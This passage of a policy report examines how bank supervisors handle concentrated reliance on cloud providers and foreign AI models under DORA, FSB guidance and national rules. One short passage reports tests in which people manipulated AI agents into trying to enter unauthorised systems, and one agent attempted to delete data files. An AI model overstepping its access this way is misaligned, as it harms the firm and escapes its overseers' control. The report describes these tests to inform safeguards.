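The case for concentration is worth considering because banks also have outages that cloud companies don't cause. MoneyAge's *Millions of banking customers hit by ‘month’ of IT outages* describes what nine British banks and building societies told a parliamentary committee about their outages in the two years to early 2025, which totalled 803 hours, or about 89 hours each. GRIP counts 151 outages, of which outside suppliers caused only 33.

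By comparison, the AWS failure of October 2025 lasted less than 15 hours. This comparison is too favorable to AWS because it counts every outage at nine institutions but only one at AWS. A bank that moves to the cloud also keeps the faults in its own software. A fair test would compare the same service before and after the move. Still, AWS can afford more engineers and spare machines than any bank in a small country, and that probably improves its reliability.

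The EU's incident reports give some support to the same view. Suppliers and other outside firms caused 29% of the major incidents in 2025, and that figure may exaggerate the number of separate failures, since every affected firm files its own report. Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 customers, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. The European Supervisory Authorities attribute peaks in February, April and May to particular events but don't single out a peak in October, when the AWS outage happened, so the outage probably did little damage to financial firms in the EU.

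One of the events behind those peaks occurred on 27 February 2025, when a storage component failed in the system that central banks run to settle large payments between euro-area banks. The system was down for about ten hours, and some people received their wages and pensions late. Public ownership and a domestic data centre did not prevent the failure, which was of a kind nobody had seen before in similar systems anywhere.

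Some firms go further and deny that using a single supplier is a risk in itself. One reply to a consultation by the ECB (2025) argued that a single provider can reduce complexity, leave attackers fewer ways in and let staff learn one system well. *AFM and DNB publish report on digital dependence in the financial sector*, by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, also defends having fewer suppliers as a legitimate strategy. Both arguments are sensible for one bank, but they leave out what happens when every bank picks the same supplier.

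In an invented example, ten banks each run their own system, and each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. Over 1,000 days, the banks lose 10 × 1,000 × 1% = 100 bank-days of service. Two or more banks fail together on about four of those days. The chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose all ten banks move to one cloud that fails on 0.2% of days. Over 1,000 days it fails twice, and all ten banks go down each time, for a total of 20 lost bank-days. Each bank is better off, since its customers lose two days of service instead of ten. But the country now has two days on which nobody can make payments, when before it had none.

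Whether the country has gained depends on how much worse a joint failure is than a single one. If a day with ten banks down is exactly ten times as bad as a day with one down, the cloud cuts the total harm by four-fifths. The cloud is worse only if a joint failure is more than about 50 times as bad, because two such days would then do more harm than 100 days with one bank down. It is hard to see how that could be true for a service such as mortgage applications, but it could be for payments. If one bank fails, its customers can use another bank's card or borrow from a friend, which they cannot do if all ten fail. All ten banks would also be waiting for the same engineers to restore service.

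The calculation assumes that banks would be completely independent of each other if they didn't share one cloud, which is rarely true. Banks that run their own machines still draw power from the same grid and buy the same security software, such as CrowdStrike's, whose faulty update in July 2024 crashed many customers' machines at once. In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the large banks' data centres kept running on generators, but many customers could not reach them because the telephone networks and card terminals had failed.

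No bank has much reason to do this calculation for the whole country, because each benefits from the more reliable service and does not bear the other nine banks' losses when the shared cloud fails. The supervisor therefore has to do it. It can let banks use the more reliable supplier but require a slower, simpler backup for the few services where a joint failure would be disastrous, so it does not have to choose between ten separate systems and one cloud.

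### What carries over from clouds to models

Cloud outages also disrupt AI models, because models run in data centres. Michigan Public lists ChatGPT and Perplexity among the services that AWS's failure disrupted. A bank that gets its fraud scores from a model therefore needs the vendor's service, the model developer's service and the underlying cloud to work at the same time. If each failed on 0.2% of days, independently of the others, the scores would be missing on about 0.6% of days.

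The latest survey figures suggest that finance relies on a few model developers about as heavily as it does on a few cloud providers. Of the 342 financial firms that told the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance which developers' models they used, 76% named OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic. Firms could give several answers, so these percentages are not market shares and can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl index. When AI vendors and regulators are included, the same three developers received a little over half of all mentions. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three model suppliers had 44%, but the two surveys asked different firms different questions, so the difference may not reflect a trend.

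The Cambridge sample also includes many small firms, and more than a third of its firms had 50 employees or fewer. Among banks and other traditional institutions, 64% named OpenAI, compared with 85% of financial technology companies. Firms that used any foundation model named nearly three developers each on average. But a bank that uses one model for writing software and another for answering customers does not necessarily have a substitute for either.

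A shared model can also be wrong everywhere at once while running normally, a danger with no close parallel in a cloud outage. Suppose fraudsters in the invented country find a way of describing payments that makes the foreign model misclassify them as rent. The model still answers every request on time and clears about 95% of its 160,000 daily payments. Human reviewers still get about 8,000 a day, and no alarm goes off. The banks learn of the problem when victims complain, perhaps weeks later. By then, the fraudsters could have used the same trick at every bank that uses either of the two larger vendors.

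When a country's banks all rely on one model, they may have fewer errors and outages, but each one can affect every bank at once. The most popular model may be popular because it catches more fraud than its rivals, in which case a country that keeps using it loses less to fraud on an ordinary day. Its developer can also correct a mistake for all the banks at once, but fraudsters can exploit any uncorrected mistake at every bank.

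Having different banks use different models helps less if those models make the same mistakes, and evidence suggests they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

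Models from the same company had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models made very similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure accounts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right.

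Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and neither study tested fraud screening. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but if the trend has continued, competitors' models are more likely to share the mistakes that remain. A bank's own instructions to the model and rules for when to hold a payment may reduce the overlap.

The 60% figure also does not apply directly to fraud checks. A fraud check has only two answers, hold or clear, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The supervisor needs to know how often the second model misses a fraud that the first has missed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bank uses one model to check another and that each misses 10% of frauds. If their errors are unrelated, the second model catches nine-tenths of the frauds the first misses, and both miss only 1%. If the second misses half of the frauds the first misses,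 both miss 5%.

Banks have the data needed to calculate that number, which public leaderboards cannot provide. They know which of last year's payments turned out to be fraudulent. If each vendor runs its current model on the same set of those payments, the supervisor can count the frauds that every model clears. A high count would mean that the country has fewer independent fraud checks than models, regardless of the Herfindahl index.

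## Supervising through banks and payment firms

Any authority that licenses banks can supervise a foreign AI model through the banks that use it. The authority holds each bank responsible for its whole service, including the parts other companies run, and the bank must obtain the information, tests and commitments that the authority expects. For example, although a supervisor cannot order a foreign developer to test its model on last year's fraud cases, it can order a bank to have the test done.

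A bank can give a task to a supplier but keeps the responsibility for it, a principle much older than AI. DORA makes financial firms fully responsible for their legal duties at all times, whoever runs their technology. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the chair of the ECB's supervisory board told the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks that their banks were "fully accountable" for the risks of outsourced technology.

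### What the bank has to do

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed a "menu" of 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. It published the final version on 15 October, with additions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third parties, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Four of the practices cover how the whole firm is run, including the board's role and the division of responsibilities. The other eight follow an AI system from the decision to use it to its daily operation, and the last covers third-party AI. All 12 are voluntary. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop them for the risks of the most advanced models, although some would help.

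The bank's work starts with due diligence, which means investigating a supplier before signing a contract. In its June draft, the FSB recommends using model cards, documents in which developers describe a model's data, intended uses and known errors, but concedes that they are rarely written with finance in mind. A bank can learn from a model card how a developer built and tested a model, but probably not how often the model misses frauds written in the bank's own language.

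If a supplier will not provide enough information, the FSB suggests "compensating controls". The bank can test the model more heavily, try it first on tasks where mistakes matter little, or have staff check more of its work. It can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to pay for losses, though compensation paid months later would not restart a stopped payment. The FSB calls these controls sub-optimal and accepts that a bank may have to go without the model.

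In one of its examples, an insurer's vendor admitted that it did not fully understand how its foundation model reached its answers. The insurer gave the model to only some of its claims staff, had qualified people check the output and let none of it go directly to customers. Those precautions are sensible for insurance claims, which can wait a day, but an instant payment leaves no time for a person to check the output.

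Before using a model, the bank should validate it, ideally through staff who did not choose or build it. Validation is useful only if the bank is willing to reject or postpone the model. Freas, Werry and Simon, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, summarise the case of a large bank that built a trading model and found in tests that it did not consistently beat the old one. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

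Monitoring continues after launch. One firm in the FSB's examples asks a model the same question several times, hours or days apart, to see whether the answers stay similar. Some banks read vendors' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. For fraud checks, the bank also has to compare the model's decisions with the frauds that customers later report. In the invented country, the model's clearance rate stayed at about 95% when fraudsters disguised their payments as rent, so a bank that watched only that rate would not have noticed the fraud.

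The bank must also decide what the model may do alone. The FSB's draft called for human approval of high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transactions above a set amount, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. In the invented country, the foreign model clears 152,000 flagged payments a day. Human reviewers already handle 8,000 others and have time for only 2,000 more, or about 1.3% of the payments the model now clears alone. The supervisor would have to set the threshold very high or make the banks hire more reviewers.

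People can instead approve the rules that a model proposes. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank whose AI agents monitor more than 80 million signals a day and suggest new fraud rules, which staff review before they take effect. The system now drives 75% of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. Each approved rule affects many payments, so this approach saves time but makes a careless approval more harmful.

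Agents need firm technical limits as well as human approval. DIGIT reports that in tests at a large life insurer, people manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The FSB's draft had suggested that firms could adapt their personnel rules and treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase and the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and market firms, objected to the phrase. The FSB dropped the idea from the final version, according to a short item on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026). The change seems right, since a bank can't discipline a model or assume that it understands an instruction as an employee would.

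### The contract that DORA requires

The EU has turned many of these expectations into law. Article 28 of DORA requires a financial firm to investigate a technology supplier before signing and to decide whether the service supports a "critical or important" function. The firm must be able to end the contract if the supplier seriously breaks its terms or proves weak on security, or if the arrangement prevents the supervisor from overseeing the firm effectively. That last ground could matter a great deal if a foreign developer refuses to answer questions.

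Under Article 29, a firm that wants a supplier for a critical function must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether the firm already relies on the same company or its affiliates. It must also weigh the risks of long chains of subcontractors, especially outside the EU. These duties do not require the firm to consider whether its competitors depend on the same model.

Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. The main terms that bear on foreign models are these, together with a related Commission regulation of 2025 on subcontractors:

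| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and information | The supplier cooperates with the firm's supervisors | The firm, its chosen auditors and its supervisors may inspect the supplier and copy documents |
| Changes | Agreed service levels, including how the parties revise them | Notice of any development that could materially affect the service |
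| Data location | The countries where the supplier works and holds data, with advance notice of a move | The same |
| Subcontractors | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical work, and on what conditions | Subcontractors grant the same audit rights as the supplier |
| Termination | Minimum notice periods and the return of data | A transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running |

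If the invented country were in the EU, each of the two larger fraud-screening vendors would have to persuade its subcontractor, the model developer, to accept inspections by banks the developer had never dealt with.

DORA does not mention new model versions. A developer could argue that an update that improves the average score is not a "material" development, even if the new version misses a kind of fraud the old one caught. A careful bank would therefore write into the contract that any change of model or version counts as material. A bank that downloads an open-weight model itself has no supplier to sign such a clause.

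Notice of a change to a model is useful only if it gives the bank enough time to do the work the change requires. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a model, the vendor takes 14 days to tell the bank, and the bank needs 56 days to validate the replacement. The bank has only 46 days left, so it must spend ten days either using a replacement it has not finished validating or working without a model.

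### Britain and four other countries

Britain supervises banks' use of foreign AI models through its policies on outsourcing and model risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects a bank to notify it before outsourcing anything material. The contract should give the bank, its auditors and the regulators rights of access, audit and information, and cover subcontractors and data location. The PRA has no general rule that data must stay in Britain.

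Since May 2024 the PRA has also had principles for managing model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Under these principles, a bank should list its models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them and restrict their use where they prove weak. It should also make a senior manager responsible for this work and hold the models it buys to the same standards as its own. Formally, the principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so many small banks and all payment companies fall outside them. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives firms non-binding examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and AI testing programmes.

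Australia has some of the strictest requirements outside Europe. Its prudential standard on operational risk took effect in July 2025, and older contracts with suppliers had to comply by July 2026. Contracts with material suppliers must let the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority see documents and visit the supplier. A bank must notify the authority before sending material work abroad, and must have a policy for managing risks from its suppliers' own suppliers. The authority can therefore learn of a foreign dependency before it begins, if the bank knows about it.

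Canada will apply a single set of model risk expectations to all federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. The expectations explicitly cover AI, including models that a firm buys. They will apply to small institutions in proportion to their size and risk, whereas the PRA's principles formally exempt many small UK firms.

Singapore relies more on cooperation. In November 2025, its central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. It had already brought banks, technology companies and consultants together in a consortium called Project MindForge, which published a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026, according to the FSB. In such a project, the supervisor can question suppliers without a legal order, but the suppliers can decline to answer.

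A country with a large market can make demands of foreign payment firms, as India has done. In 2018 its central bank required companies to store domestic payment data only in India. In July 2021 the bank barred Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers because it was not satisfied that the company had complied. It lifted the ban in June 2022, after Mastercard had complied. Mastercard wanted to keep growing in a country of well over a billion people, and a small country cannot offer that incentive.

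### What supervisors asked for in 2026

The ECB's letter of 7 July was mainly about attackers who use AI. New models can find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them far faster than before. The ECB therefore told the 110 banks it supervises directly to submit plans for stronger defences by 31 October, as Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports. The order also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026). The ECB can instruct these units because, unlike a model developer's subsidiary, they need a European banking licence.

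The plans must cover suppliers too. Banks have to check whether their technology suppliers can repair newly discovered weaknesses quickly, and the ECB suggests writing arrangements for urgent repairs into contracts. Buch also promised to compare the plans and share the findings with the banks. The comparison may show where many banks are counting on the same supplier to repair its software first.

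The ECB recognised that the work would take up scarce staff and postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. Staff are even scarcer in a small country, where banks have fewer specialists to answer the supervisor's requests. The supervisor may get more useful answers if it drops an old request when it makes a new one.

The ECB has also asked banks in the euro area to map where they use AI, including through outside suppliers, so that they can switch systems off and restart them safely. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a Reuters report based on six unnamed people. To comply, a bank that buys fraud scores would need to know what its vendor does when the underlying model stops. The vendor might hold every payment, clear every payment or switch to simpler rules, and the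 bank should choose among these in advance.

According to the same report, the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators are asking banks what limits they put on AI agents, whether people still make the key decisions and how they would shut an agent down. The regulators, which all declined to comment, also ask whether banks use Chinese-built technology. American supervisors evidently worry about foreign models too, although the leading developers are American. British supervisors are asking the biggest banks to re-examine the standalone backups that could keep them running after an attack on their main systems. They prefer cooperation to new rules.

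### The case for working through banks

This route has the advantage of making clear who must act. A customer whose payment disappears can complain to the bank, and the supervisor can fine the bank without first establishing whether the vendor, the cloud company or the model was at fault. The bank chose the supplier and profits from the service. It also knows what it uses the model for, which the developer may not.

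The supervisor needs no new law either, and it can adjust its demands to the risk. The GFMA argues that many AI risks are familiar and that banks should manage them mostly through their existing arrangements for models, suppliers and security. It says a separate set of AI rules would duplicate that work, and different rules in every country would make international banks build several systems for the same purpose. It also wants lighter documentation and testing for low-risk internal tools. These points are reasonable, although they come from the firms that would pay for stricter rules.

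The GFMA also told the FSB that banks may lack the bargaining power to get protective terms from AI suppliers, may struggle to replace them and may not get the information they need to manage the risks. It therefore wants authorities to treat reliance on a few AI suppliers as a problem for the whole system and not just for each bank. Banks have an interest in shifting the burden to someone else. But the GFMA's members include some of the largest banks in the world, and if they find developers hard to bargain with, a mid-sized bank in a small country will find it harder.

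Developers have said little in public about the FSB's proposals. The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 responses, including some from banks, trade bodies, card companies and many small AI firms, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Some of these companies may have replied in confidence or through a trade body, but none has committed in the published responses to the third-party practice, which depends on their cooperation.

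### What developers will sign

Large banks negotiate private contracts, so a developer's standard terms show what customers with little bargaining power get. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with OpenAI Ireland, while customers elsewhere contract with the American company. A European bank can sue an Irish company more easily, though that company may not control the model.

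Developers' usual terms and DORA seem to differ most on audit rights. Large AI suppliers commonly meet customers' audit rights with certificates and outside auditors' reports rather than customer inspections, according to *OpenAI Data Processing Addendum*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The audit rights in OpenAI's addendum also come from data protection law, so they help a bank check how OpenAI handles personal data, but not find out why a model cleared a fraudulent payment.

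EU rules let a bank use certificates and pooled audits, in which several customers share one audit. For critical functions, the bank must judge whether a certificate is adequate and may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely. A mid-sized bank can probably get a certificate from a model developer, but a right to inspect is doubtful unless the developer offers one to all its financial customers.

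Other terms leave similar gaps. ConductAtlas explains that a customer may end its contract if it objects to a new OpenAI subcontractor handling its data and cannot resolve the dispute. That right protects a bank only if it has another model ready; otherwise, ending the contract would stop its fraud checks. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a model and Anthropic at least 60 days, but these notices set a fixed date, whereas DORA requires a transition period that suits the bank. Where OpenAI stores data in a customer's country but processes it abroad, a contract that names only the storage location would not satisfy DORA.

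Developers also leave customers to judge the model's answers. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), an early version, made customers solely responsible for evaluating whether output was accurate and suitable for their purpose. This fits the supervisor's principle that the bank is accountable. It also means that the developer and the supervisor both hold the bank responsible for mistakes that only the developer can correct at their source.

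Banks can often get better terms from a cloud company. For years, the largest cloud companies have offered financial customers special contracts that give audit rights to the bank and its supervisor. A bank that uses a foreign model through one of these companies can inspect where the model runs. That should help with questions about security and outages, but the cloud company cannot show the bank how another company trained the model.

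### Validating what the bank cannot see

Model risk management developed around models that a bank could inspect. A validator normally checks whether the method makes sense, whether the training data suit the purpose and whether the results hold up in use. With another company's foundation model, the bank can usually check only the results. In the Bank of England and FCA's survey, 54% of firms found model risk principles hard to apply to vendors' models.

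According to the GFMA, most of the large language models that financial firms use come from a few suppliers, which do not share their training data, testing methods or validation data. The GFMA therefore asks supervisors to accept other kinds of validation. That seems fair for fraud checks, because a bank can test a model on thousands of past cases whose outcomes it knows. It is less satisfactory for rare events, because a bank cannot use last year's payments to find out how a model would behave during a bank run or after a new kind of fraud.

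A small country should not assume that American supervisors have filled this gap. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that commented on the FSB's draft, reports that the revised American guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI. If so, an American bank's validation file for the same model may be less complete than a foreign supervisor expects.

### The bargaining power of small markets

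Much of the difficulty comes from the small sums involved. Suppose the developer in the invented country earns one US cent for each flagged payment that its model screens. At 160,000 payments a day, the country's fraud checks bring in $584,000 a year. A mid-sized bank with a tenth of those payments accounts for $58,400. Receiving one team of inspectors could easily cost the developer more than that, so it might refuse for financial reasons alone.

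The supervisor can make the developer more likely to agree by having every bank ask for the same terms. The developer then has to consider the whole $584,000, and no bank can gain an advantage by accepting less. That is still a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, so the wording of the terms matters more than the threat of losing the business. If the supervisor copies DORA's terms, it asks only for what the developer's European customers already have to request, and a developer that has agreed to them for a bank in Frankfurt has little left to draft. New clauses written by the supervisor would cost the developer more to accept than to refuse.

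For instant payments, a term requiring early notice of a new version would probably help the banks more than a right to visit an office in San Francisco, and it would be much less of a burden on the developer. The supervisor could insist on notice, incident reports and the name of every company that handles the data, and accept an outside auditor's report in place of a visit. If the developer refuses those terms, the banks can keep the model only for work that can wait and use something else to decide which payments go through.

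## Overseeing providers directly under the EU's DORA

A bank bargaining alone can rarely make a foreign technology company open its records. In the EU, once the authorities have designated the company as a critical provider under DORA, they can question it directly, inspect its offices and recommend changes. The provider does not need this designation, or anyone's permission, to sell its services. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), DORA's formal title, each bank remains fully responsible for what it buys.

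The three European Supervisory Authorities share this work. The European Banking Authority is responsible for banking, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for financial markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority for insurers and pension funds.

### Which services count

The authorities can designate only companies that provide information and communication technology (ICT) services. Springlex's *Article 1 Information to be provided by ICT third-party service provider*, an online copy of a related EU rule, includes the legal definition, which covers "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users inside or outside a company "on an ongoing basis". The definition includes rented hardware but excludes traditional analogue telephone services.

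Access to a model through an API fits this definition because the developer provides it for as long as the contract lasts, making it an ongoing digital service whether or not it is labelled AI. A vendor's fraud scores qualify for the same reason.

An open-weight model that a bank downloads probably does not count as an ICT service, because the developer publishes a file and provides no ongoing service. If the bank runs the model on rented cloud machines, the rental is an ICT service, but its provider is the cloud company, not the developer.

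### From the registers to designation

The authorities start with the registers of information, in which financial firms list their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities collected this data and then assessed the suppliers together with national supervisors.

Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria for the authorities to consider. The first is how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and their total assets. The others are how important those firms are to the financial system, how much firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

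Financial firms have too many suppliers for the authorities to study each one closely, so the European Commission split the assessment into two stages in a supplementary regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 22.2.2024 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2024). The first stage uses minimum thresholds to shorten the list of suppliers, as GRIP's *DORA regulation outlining process for identifying critical ICT third-parties published* explains. For systemic impact, the threshold is 10% of the firms in a category, such as banks or insurers, measured by number and by total assets. Only services that support critical or important functions count towards it.

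In the second stage, the authorities study the remaining suppliers more closely. To judge whether firms could replace a supplier, the authorities consider how many competitors it has, whether any of them offers the same service, and what it would cost to move data and work to another supplier, according to the recitals that Springlex reproduces.

A model developer could meet these criteria without contracting with any bank, because Article 31 also counts firms that rely on a supplier through subcontractors. If the invented country were in the EU, the 160,000 flagged payments that two vendors send to the foreign model each day would be evidence of this kind of reliance. But the authorities can count only the dependencies that banks have found and entered in their registers.

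A small member state also has little effect on the result, because the authorities measure dependence across the whole EU. Suppose the invented country's banks held 1% of the EU's bank assets. If all of them relied on the developer, they would add only one percentage point towards the 10% threshold. The developer could therefore screen four-fifths of one country's flagged payments without counting as critical for the EU.

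The vendors might also be exempt from direct oversight, because DORA excludes a supplier that serves customers in only one member state if those customers are active only there. National authorities may still oversee a supplier that matters to their own country, so the invented country would have to oversee its vendors under its own law.

Before designating a supplier, the authorities tell it the result of their assessment. The supplier then has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement, which the authorities must consider. If they designate the supplier, oversight starts within a month of the final notification, and the supplier must tell its financial customers about the designation, as Advisera's *Article 31* sets out. A supplier can also apply for designation itself.

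The first round took more than six months, from the collection of registers in April 2025 to the publication of the list in November. At that pace, a model that banks adopted in May 2026 would appear in the registers in spring 2027, and its developer could be on the list late that year. The developer may well have retired that version by then, but the authorities designate the company rather than the model, so a new version does not restart the process.

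### The first 19 providers

On 18 November 2025 the authorities published a list of 19 critical providers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as a mix of cloud companies, data centre operators, telecommunications providers and specialist financial technology firms. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, the data centre company Equinix, the telephone company Orange and the market data provider Bloomberg.

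The list includes no stand-alone model developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are absent. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on the list, and they develop models and sell other companies' models through their clouds. A bank that uses an Anthropic model through AWS is therefore buying from an overseen provider, while a bank that buys the same model directly from Anthropic is not.

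Other important suppliers are missing too. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their traffic, is not one of the 19. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) points out that a global outage at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and other services on the day the authorities published the list. The law firm suggests that the authorities could watch such companies indirectly, by examining how designated providers choose and manage their subcontractors.

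The authorities must update the list every year. Business Quarter's account of a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 still refers to the original 19 and reports no new designation. Officials there thought dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

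The first year of oversight has yielded little public evidence about the 19 designated providers. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the authorities' annual incident report, which deals with failures that financial firms reported. The report cannot show whether a designated provider has become more reliable. The authorities have to publish penalties and unresolved refusals to follow recommendations, but not every finding. If they publish nothing, the providers could be cooperating, or the examiners could have barely begun.

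### A year of oversight

Each provider deals mainly with one of the three authorities, its lead overseer. The choice depends on the total assets of the financial firms that use the provider, not on expertise in the provider's technology. The European Banking Authority leads if banks hold the largest share of those assets, and the insurance authority leads if insurers do.

A joint examination team of staff from the European authorities and national supervisors carries out much of the oversight. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the European authorities' own staff for this work at about 30 from 2026. That is fewer than two people for each provider, and some providers run hundreds of services. National supervisors contribute more staff, but they need the same specialists to examine their banks.

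Every year, the lead overseer writes a plan of what it wants to achieve with each provider and how. The provider sees a draft and has 15 days to explain how the plan might affect its customers outside finance. The team then examines areas like security, backup arrangements, incident reporting and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. Providers pay fees for the oversight, so national taxpayers don't bear the full cost of examining a foreign company.

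This arrangement gives a small member state a seat on the Oversight Forum, the committee that prepares designations. Its staff may also join an examination team that can question a company too large for the country to question alone. In return, once the lead overseer has adopted its plan for a provider, national authorities may take measures concerning that provider only with the overseer's agreement.

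### What the overseer can demand

DORA gives the lead overseer the following powers over a designated provider:

| Power | What the overseer can do | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Obtain contracts, policies, audit and incident reports, and details of subcontractors | Daily penalty, if the request is a formal decision |
| Investigation | Examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives and interview others who consent | Daily penalty |
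| Inspection | Enter the provider's business premises in the EU | Daily penalty |
| Follow-up report | Ask what the provider has done about earlier recommendations | Daily penalty |
| Recommendation | Propose changes to security, contract terms or subcontracting | Public notice and action through the banks |

The overseer can ask for information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. A provider may decline a simple request, but any information it does give must not be incorrect or misleading. A formal decision obliges the provider to answer by a deadline and can lead to a penalty. A sensible overseer would try the simple request first, since a decision takes longer and the provider may appeal it.

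With these powers, the overseer could learn far more about a model developer than a mid-sized bank can from a certificate. It could ask for a list of the subcontractors that run the model, the reports on its last ten outages and the tests the developer runs before releasing a new version. It could also compare the developer's promises about data storage with its actual arrangements.

The overseer can inspect sites outside the EU only if the provider consents and the foreign government does not object. Its authority is therefore weakest at the headquarters and data centres where an American developer keeps most of what an examiner might want to see.

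### How much the penalty could hurt

If a provider refuses to cooperate, the overseer must hear its side and give it at least 30 days to comply before imposing a penalty. The penalty is up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, charged each day until it complies, for at most six months.

A hypothetical provider with annual sales of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million a day, so it faces a maximum penalty of €1 million a day, or about €180 million over 180 days. The maximum total is always roughly 0.5% of annual sales, because it is 1% of daily sales for half a year. By comparison, EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of annual sales.

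The penalty would probably be enough to make this provider hand over routine documents, since few companies would pay €1 million a day to avoid sending an audit report they already have. But if the provider's annual profit were 20% of its revenue, or €7.3 billion, the whole penalty would take about 2.5% of that profit. The provider might pay that to protect the details of how it trains its models.

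The result also depends on how much the company earns from European finance. If this provider's sales to EU financial firms were €200 million a year, the maximum penalty would equal 90% of those sales, and the provider might prefer leaving the market to cooperating. A cloud company that earns billions from European banks would be unlikely to leave over the same sum. The penalty could therefore be too small to matter much to a large developer as a whole, yet large enough to make it give up a minor line of business.

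There is also some doubt about whose turnover counts. DORA refers to the worldwide turnover of the "critical ICT third-party service provider", and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some providers on the list are EU subsidiaries. A company might argue that only the subsidiary's sales count. If a court agreed and the subsidiary had a tenth of the group's sales, the maximum in the example would fall from €180 million to €18 million.

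### When a provider rejects a recommendation

An overseer can fine a provider for refusing to report what it has done about a recommendation, but not for doing nothing about it, as long as the provider reports this truthfully.

Recommendations can still be far-reaching. The overseer may recommend how a provider should release security updates, or that it change contract terms that create a single point of failure. It may also ask the provider not to use a subcontractor outside the EU for critical or important functions if the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk. When the provider is a model developer, recommendations on contract terms may be the overseer's most useful tool, since it could call for a longer notice period before the developer retires any model that banks use for payments.

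The provider has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it does not reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer publishes a notice naming the company and describing the problem. The notice could cost the provider more than the daily penalty if it makes banks choose a competitor, but that threat is weak when no competitor is ready to replace it.

National supervisors then act through the banks they license. They tell the banks about the risks and check whether the banks are dealing with them. If a bank does too little, its supervisor can warn it that a formal decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can order the bank to stop using the provider's service, partly or completely, until the provider has dealt with the risks. It can also order the bank to end the contract.

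This process is slow by the standards of the AI industry. The overseer has up to three months after an inspection to issue recommendations. Another 60 days for the provider's answer and 60 for the warning to the bank bring the total to about seven months. If a provider gives notice as short as Anthropic's 60 days before withdrawing a model, the model that worried the inspectors could be withdrawn long before a supervisor could order banks to stop using it.

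Suspension would also hurt the banks first. If the invented country's supervisor ordered its banks to stop using the foreign model, human reviewers could check only 10,000 of the 160,000 flagged payments that the model screens each day. The other 150,000 would have to wait or go through unchecked, as in an outage. Under DORA, supervisors must consider whether a suspension would endanger a bank's own operations, and here it plainly would. The developer can work this out, so the threat of suspension will put little pressure on it until the banks have another way to screen payments.

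### What an EU subsidiary provides

A provider from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of being designated. If it does not, financial firms in the EU must stop using its services. Because the rule also binds these firms, their supervisors can enforce it without the cooperation of a foreign court.

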